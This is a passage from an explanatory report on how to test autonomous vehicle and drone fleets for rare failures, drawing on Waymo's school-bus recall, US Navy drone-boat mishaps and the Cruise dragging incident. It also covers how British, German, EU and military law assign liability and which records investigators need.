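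Adding cars does not help, because ten thousand cars also produce only 365 fleet-days in a year. An operator needs three years without a mass stoppage to show that they happen less than once a year, and thirty years to show that they happen less than once a decade. A single stoppage in the first year would raise the upper limit for that year from 3 stoppages to about 4.7.

Even 365 may overstate the number of relevant trials, because most days put little strain on a fleet. If mass stoppages happen only during blackouts and the city had two blackouts that year, the operator has two relevant trials. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78% for the chance that the next blackout stops the fleet. After ten blackouts without a mass stoppage, the limit would still be 26%.

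### One fault in 3,067 cars

These calculations also assume that the software stays the same. If an operator replaces it every six weeks, no version runs for more than 42 fleet-days, and 42 days without a mass stoppage are consistent with a rate as high as 26 a year. This calculation treats each version as new, which is too strict if most of the code stays the same. Combining all versions, as Waymo does in its crash statistics, gives a good estimate of the average effect but can hide a fault in the latest version.

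Waymo's school-bus recall shows how such a fault can spread. In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. All the recalled cars shared the fault, which made them drive past stopped buses. Waymo had updated all 3,067 of them by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Miles driven before the August release could not have revealed the fault, because that release introduced it.

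The violations continued after the update. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that it had updated the software, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). In one of the five, a Waymo car drove on while a student who had just walked past it was still crossing the road. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain the 20th violation, on 1 December.

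The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children use the buses. On 24 November the federal road safety regulator asked in an email whether Waymo had done so and whether it had a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). That month it also tested its software with school buses in Austin. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

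At least one of the later violations had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong advice. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators. A test of the car's software alone would not have caught this mistake.

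The August release may not explain all the earlier cases either. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before that release.

The violation on 12 January caused no crash, so it does not appear in the crash record. A better measure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally. By the rule of three, Waymo could show that this share is below one in a thousand if its cars stopped correctly for 3,000 buses in a row. It would have to restart the count after any update that might affect how the cars recognise buses or request help.

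### The Navy's drone boats

Military trials involve fewer vehicles and less time, but testers can create harder conditions. Two US Navy trials in 2025 exposed serious failures. In one, in May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and idled, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that draws on The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The drifting boats could have endangered other vessels, and crews did not finish towing them to shore until 9 am the next day.

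The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that such difficulties are inherent in developing weapons, according to All Global News' *Anduril Autonomous Weapons*.

In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, Jeans reported for Reuters. In a video of the collision, the moving boat approaches at high speed and hits a wave before riding over the stalled one, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The start-up Saronic had built one of the boats and its competitor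 BlackSea Technologies the other. A few weeks before the collision, an accident with another BlackSea boat had thrown the captain of a support boat into the water, according to the version of Jeans's report in Dawn.

These accounts do not explain why the second boat failed to avoid the first. The second boat's sensors may have missed the stalled boat, or shared software may have shown it as still moving. A sensor failure would support requiring every vehicle to be safe by itself, while a shared software error would support requiring a safety case for the orchestrator.

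Anduril has a point, because trials are meant to find faults, and it is better to tow boats home from an exercise than to lose them in battle. But trials improve safety only if the Navy finds the cause and repeats the test. The boats that idled in May count as one failed fleet launch, however many there were. If the Navy repaired the software and the next ten launches went well, the chance of failure at the following launch could still be as high as 26%.

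### Causing rare failures on purpose

Operators can create blackouts and lost links in a simulator or on a test site instead of waiting thirty years for them to happen. Simulation can also reveal dangerous software before anyone puts it on a road. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator with realistic traffic in which researchers tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving program. In about 6,000 test runs, the simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate. The planning module received perfect information about the car's surroundings, so a real car with imperfect sensors could do even worse.

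Carefully chosen tests can reduce the number of runs needed. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes 118 cases of 15 seconds each, weighted so that the results give an estimate of the accident rate. Together they take about half an hour of driving, instead of billions of miles. Tests this short suit sudden dangers such as a car cutting in, but they would miss a queue for remote assistance, which can take twenty minutes to build up.

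In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something, such as by cutting the radio link or feeding the orchestrator outdated positions. Tsai and Hariri did this by corrupting a car's orders, and Wang and colleagues by dropping messages at a junction. The main advantage is speed. Suppose a fleet loses its link about ten times a year. If engineers simulate 300 such outages and none causes a mass stoppage, fewer than 1% of outages should cause one, which means less than one stoppage in ten years. Gathering the same evidence from normal operation would take thirty years without a mass stoppage.

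The result holds only if the simulated outages are as varied as real ones. Cutting the link 300 times on the same quiet evening provides little more information than cutting it once. Engineers also cannot test every combination of faults, since 20 faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Harm from interactions among many vehicles is the hardest to reproduce in simulation, because a simulator contains only the interactions its designers included. A simulator in which batteries never run out, for example, would have missed the loop of empty batteries and delayed tow trucks in San Francisco on 4 July. Nobody can describe the decisions of a city's drivers, pedestrians and police officers as exactly as Amazon can describe those of its warehouse robots.

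Staged rollout uses real traffic, so it can reveal interactions that a simulator leaves out. But some problems appear only above a certain number of vehicles. If a street has room for 15 cars, a new planner may work with 5 or 10 cars but block the street with 20. Spreading 20 test cars across a whole city would not reveal the problem. To find it, the operator has to send them to the same district at the same time, with staff ready to move them.

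### What would change people's minds

The four views of orchestrator safety call for different evidence:

| View | Evidence its supporters could accept | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Make every vehicle safe by itself | Vehicles stay safe under bad orders and lost links | Vehicles that pass these tests still block streets together |
| Give the orchestrator its own safety case | Fleet-level limits hold in crowded conditions and after updates | Fleets without such limits do just as well |
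| Rely on a responsible commander | Realistic trials in which commanders correctly predict what the fleet will do | Commanders are still often surprised after long practice |
| Forbid some decisions | For the legal argument, proof that commanders cannot foresee the strikes they authorise | Reliable foresight, but this would answer only the legal argument |

Ordinary mileage cannot distinguish between the first two views because a normal fleet uses both kinds of protection at once. A test programme could switch them on and off separately by simulating the same fleet of 100 vehicles in four versions: with no added protection, with on-board checks only, with fleet-level limits only, and with both. Each version would go through the same 300 scenarios, making 1,200 runs. The scenarios would include lost links, false positions, bad stop commands and crowded evenings with no failures. People who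 did not build the software would choose the scenarios and keep them secret until the test.

The evaluators would count collisions, blocked emergency routes and stranded vehicles separately, because a protection that reduces one may increase another. If on-board checks alone worked as well as both protections together, there would be little reason to require a separate safety case for the orchestrator. If they prevented the collisions but left streets blocked, the case for fleet-level limits would be strong. The second outcome seems more likely, because Wang and colleagues found that cars that gave way separately at a single junction often ended up in deadlock.

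With 300 runs per version, the evaluators could easily distinguish a fleet that blocks an emergency route in 10% of scenarios from one that does so in 2%, because they would expect about 30 blockages from the first and 6 from the second. They should then repeat some scenarios with at least twenty real vehicles on a closed site. If the real vehicles jammed where the simulated ones did not, the simulator would need correcting before anyone relied on its other results. After each major update, the operator would rerun the simulations with some new scenarios, so that developers could not tune the software to a known test.

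Evaluators could test the military view by asking commanders to write down, before each run, where the vehicles will go, what they might attack and what would make them stop. The Pentagon could add this to the later sprints of its orchestrator contest at little cost. If commanders predicted the fleet's behaviour well even when the link failed or the situation changed, the ministries would have much better grounds for relying on their judgement. If they often failed to foresee which targets the fleet would attack, the Red Cross's legal argument for limits would be stronger, though no score could resolve its ethical objection.

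## Who answers when a directed vehicle does harm?

Even a fleet that passes every test will sometimes hurt someone, and then somebody has to compensate the victim, correct the fault and perhaps face punishment. Suppose a city closes a road at 10 pm for a crew to repair a gas main. At 10:10 an orchestrator sends a driverless taxi down that road. The car stops at a row of cones and requests help from a remote assistant, who looks at the camera picture for a few seconds and approves a path round the cones. The car then hits a worker and breaks her leg.

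One company built the car and its driving software, another supplied the orchestrator, and a third runs the taxi service. The assistant works for a call centre that the taxi company hired. The car's maker can argue that the car stopped and requested help. The orchestrator's supplier can argue that the taxi company never connected the road-closure feed. The taxi company can argue that the assistant approved the path, and the assistant can argue that the picture did not show the worker.

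On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a Californian freeway. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. In June the company had recalled nearly 3,900 cars whose software failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo develops the driving software and runs the service, so it was clear whom the regulator should restrict. This is harder to decide when separate companies do these jobs.

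### Britain names two companies in advance

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, two bodies must take responsibility for a driverless vehicle before it carries passengers. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the vehicle's maker or the developer of its driving software, must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during a journey.

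The worker would not have to prove who was at fault before being paid. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims if an automated car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains. The insurer could try to recover it from the orchestrator's supplier, but would probably have to prove negligence, because Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software on a remote server.

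Different rules govern penalties. A human driver who ignored the closure would break the law, so the car has committed a "traffic infraction". The transport secretary can order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The entity avoids these orders only if the operator's breach of its licensing rules "wholly caused" the infraction. Here the car itself drove past the cones, so the entity would probably remain answerable even if the operator had ignored the closure notice. The Department for Transport also wants the driving system to keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives when a remote assistant helps it.

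The taxi company could not pass its legal duties to the call centre, because the department expects operators to keep ultimate responsibility for work they contract out. The assistant would be an important witness, and the transport secretary can require an operator to take all reasonable steps to produce anyone who has done paid work for it, including someone abroad who attends by video.

The orchestrator's supplier is neither a self-driving entity nor an operator, so it needs no licence and the regulator cannot demand information from it. However, the Act's definition of a vehicle's equipment includes software and electronics outside the vehicle that interact with equipment inside it. A dispatch server arguably fits that definition, so the regulator might hold the self-driving entity responsible for the server's effect on the car's driving. But the Act defines control as control of a vehicle's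 motion, which does not obviously include choosing a road.

The Act also allows compensation for "inconvenience or annoyance", which could help people stuck behind a line of stalled robotaxis. But the regulator must first find an infraction or a breach of the rules, and there may be neither if forty lawful trips together block a street. The government has not yet written the licensing rules for operators, so it could still include a duty to prevent crowding.

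Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. As of October 2026, that approval was still to come and the remaining consultation was expected to begin around the turn of the year, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, an update from the trade association techUK. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

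The part of the Act on permits for driverless passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. But London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's technology in Uber cars, runs under ordinary private-hire licences that require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). If one of those cars hit a worker today, the police would probably investigate the driver first.

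### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Under this law, the vehicle's holder, in this case the taxi company, must compensate the worker even if nobody was careless. Compensation for deaths and injuries is capped at a total of €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit. The holder must also insure the technical supervisor, a person who can remotely approve manoeuvres or switch off the automation.

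If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to reach a safe state, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it, and refuse one that would endanger people.

A German court could therefore examine separately whether the assistant was careless and whether the car should have refused. If the camera image clearly showed a worker, both may have failed. The law gives the orchestrator no comparable role. The holder pays for injuries whichever software chose the road, but the law does not specifically require anyone to check whether dispatch software keeps sending cars into closed roads.

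### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, applies more directly to the orchestrator's supplier. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, including software, even if it runs on a remote server. The worker would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused her injury, but she would not have to prove that the supplier was careless.

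The directive makes that easier to prove. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that one is likely. The assistant's mistake would not reduce what the supplier owes her, though the supplier might later recover some of the money from the call centre.

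A taxi company that uses someone else's orchestrator is not liable under the directive just for using it. A company that writes an orchestrator for its own use counts as the manufacturer. If the carmaker includes the orchestrator in its product, the worker can claim the full amount from either the carmaker or the orchestrator's supplier.

The directive does not specify what safety people may expect from dispatch software. Judges would have to decide whether the software is defective if it misses a closure that the city announced ten minutes earlier. The directive also covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who loses two hours in a traffic jam could not claim compensation under it.

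Liability could also depend on timing. An orchestrator that a supplier delivered in 2025 falls under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software. If a later update changes the orchestrator substantially, the new rules treat it as a new product. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe their updates as small, and a record of what each update changed would let a court check that description.

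### The same mistake in an army

Now suppose the fleet belongs to an army. One morning, headquarters bans attacks on a road because refugees are using it. The orchestrator still has the previous day's map and sends an armed drone along the road to look for supply lorries. A supervisor approves the route, and the drone destroys a lorry with a family inside.

The state is responsible first. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and requires it to compensate for violations if the case demands it. The state remains responsible even if the soldiers, or their software, departed from orders. In practice, surviving relatives could rarely enforce this. Courts in one country usually refuse to hear claims against another country's military, and the American law that lets people sue the government excludes claims arising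 from combat in wartime.

Punishing an individual is more difficult. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes that their forces commit. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes.

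This doctrine presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent, and the supervisor, who trusted an old map, may have had none either. The commander could still be directly guilty, for example of launching an attack knowing that it would cause excessive civilian deaths. If officers had reported three times that week that the fleet's maps were a day late, the commander would be much more to blame than if nobody had noticed. National military law can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime, for instance as dereliction of duty.

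These knowledge requirements rightly protect commanders from punishment for harm they could not have foreseen, but they also give commanders a reason not to ask how often the orchestrator is wrong. The "should have known" standard reduces that incentive but does not remove it, because a prosecutor has to show what the commander would have learned by asking. Regular near-miss reports, addressed to the commander by name, would make it much harder for the commander to claim ignorance.

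American military suppliers have considerable protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

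A supplier of a learned orchestrator might struggle to meet the first condition, because "turn the commander's intent into tasks" is not a precise specification. The duty to warn is useful because a supplier that hides a known fault in its maps risks losing its protection.

### Is anyone really to blame?

Some philosophers think the gap in responsibility is moral as well as legal. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns during use may follow rules that nobody wrote and that its makers could not have foreseen. If it then does harm, neither its makers nor its operator can fairly be blamed.

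Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that it would be unfair to blame programmers for choices they designed the weapon to make for itself, or commanders for choices they could not control, and that punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He also holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

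The argument fits the closed-road case poorly, because an out-of-date map is an ordinary fault that engineers can foresee. Responsibility is hard to assign there because several parties each contributed a little. Matthias's responsibility gap would be wider if a learned planner had received notice of the closure and sent the car anyway, for reasons nobody could reconstruct. Even then, someone chose to put a planner with unpredictable behaviour in charge of cars, and that choice was predictable and under human control.

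Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for harm tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, in her comparison, absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this pattern. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the designers had not allowed for pedestrians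 who cross away from a crossing.

The remote assistant on the closed road is in an even weaker position, because the approval is recorded with a name and a time, whereas the decision not to connect the feed of road closures may have been made in a budget meeting a year earlier. A military supervisor whose single approval covers dozens of later decisions is exposed to blame in the same way. Investigators can counteract this if they are not looking for a culprit. The explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe inspectors who will examine accidents without assigning blame and publish non-binding recommendations.

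The most practical reply to Matthias and Sparrow is to assign responsibility beforehand. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The British self-driving entity is a civilian version of this idea, in which a company takes responsibility instead of a person.

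This works well for compensating victims and correcting faults, because neither requires anyone to have foreseen the accident. It works for blame only if the person who accepts responsibility had real power over the decision. An officer who saw the trial results and could have refused to deploy the fleet can fairly answer for deploying it, but one who signed a form on their first day in the job is another crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision they did not control.

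### What Cruise left out

All these schemes depend on investigators learning what happened, often from the company with the most to lose. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

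Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video it saw ended with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably interfered. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it by then. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

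The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal regulator and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. These sums were small for a company owned by General Motors, and losing the permits and the regulators' trust harmed it far more. The chief executive resigned within weeks of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

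Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would make such omissions riskier for individuals. A self-driving entity or operator that gives the regulator false or misleading safety information commits an offence, unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to the offence is also guilty of it. The maximum prison sentence is two years for defying a formal demand for information and five years for false or withheld safety information. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone.

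The 14-year offence would not cover the injuries to the woman in San Francisco, because Cruise withheld the information after the accident. It could apply if a second car dragged someone while the regulator was still uninformed. It could also apply in the closed-road case if the taxi company had falsely told the regulator that its orchestrator received every closure.

The orchestrator's supplier has no such duty of candour because it is not a regulated body. But anyone, including a supplier, commits an offence by deliberately destroying safety information to keep it from the regulator.

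### Records that would settle the dispute

In the closed-road case, investigators would need records from the orchestrator, the car and the assistant's screen:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The command, with the times of sending and receipt | Whether the orchestrator chose the closed road or the car found its own way there |
| The command's author | Whether it came from the planner, a human dispatcher or an intruder |
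| The state of the fleet and its map | Whether the closure had reached the orchestrator, and how many cars were waiting for help |
| What the car accepted or refused | Whether it warned of the cones, and who suggested the path round them |
| What the assistant saw, and for how long | Whether the worker was visible before the approval |
| Software versions | Whether an update had changed the planner, the car or the assistant's screen |

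If the closure arrived at 10:02 and the planner ignored it, the supplier has the most to explain. If the closure never arrived because the taxi company had not paid for the feed, the company does. If the assistant had 40 requests waiting and a blurred picture, the company's staffing is a more convincing cause than the assistant's judgement.

Current record-keeping plans focus on the car. The Department for Transport expects cars to log when they start and stop driving themselves, when a person brakes or steers, and when they detect a collision. After a crash, they would also keep sensor data and the driving system's requests to brake or steer. None of this shows why the car was on that road. Germany goes further by requiring the vehicle's holder to store external commands, software versions and connection delays when there is an accident, a near miss or an intervention by the supervisor.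 But the German list does not include the state of the rest of the fleet.

Britain is considering keeping the data for 39 months, because people normally have three years to sue for an injury. Children have longer. In England and Wales, a five-year-old injured by a robotaxi can sue until age 21, more than twelve years after the company could have deleted the records.

Storage costs are a poor reason to keep fewer records. If an operator with 3,000 cars saved 100 bytes per car every second, enough for position, charge and current order, it would collect about 26 gigabytes a day, or roughly 31 terabytes over 39 months. That fits on a few hard drives. Camera footage takes far more space, so the operator could keep it only for incidents and requests for help. Detailed location records reveal where passengers went, so the operator would need to restrict who can read them.

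The server's clock and the car's clock must also agree. If they differ by 30 seconds, nobody can tell which of two events ten seconds apart came first. If the planner is a language model, the operator must save the plan as well as the order sent to the car, because the same model may produce a different plan when engineers run it again.

The operator can also make it possible to detect later changes to the log. Each night its software computes a short code, called a hash, from that day's log and sends the code to the regulator. If anyone later deletes the line recording that the closure notice arrived, the log will no longer produce the same code. An army could send its codes to a military inspector without revealing what the log contains. The method does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, so investigators would still compare the orchestrator's log with the car's.
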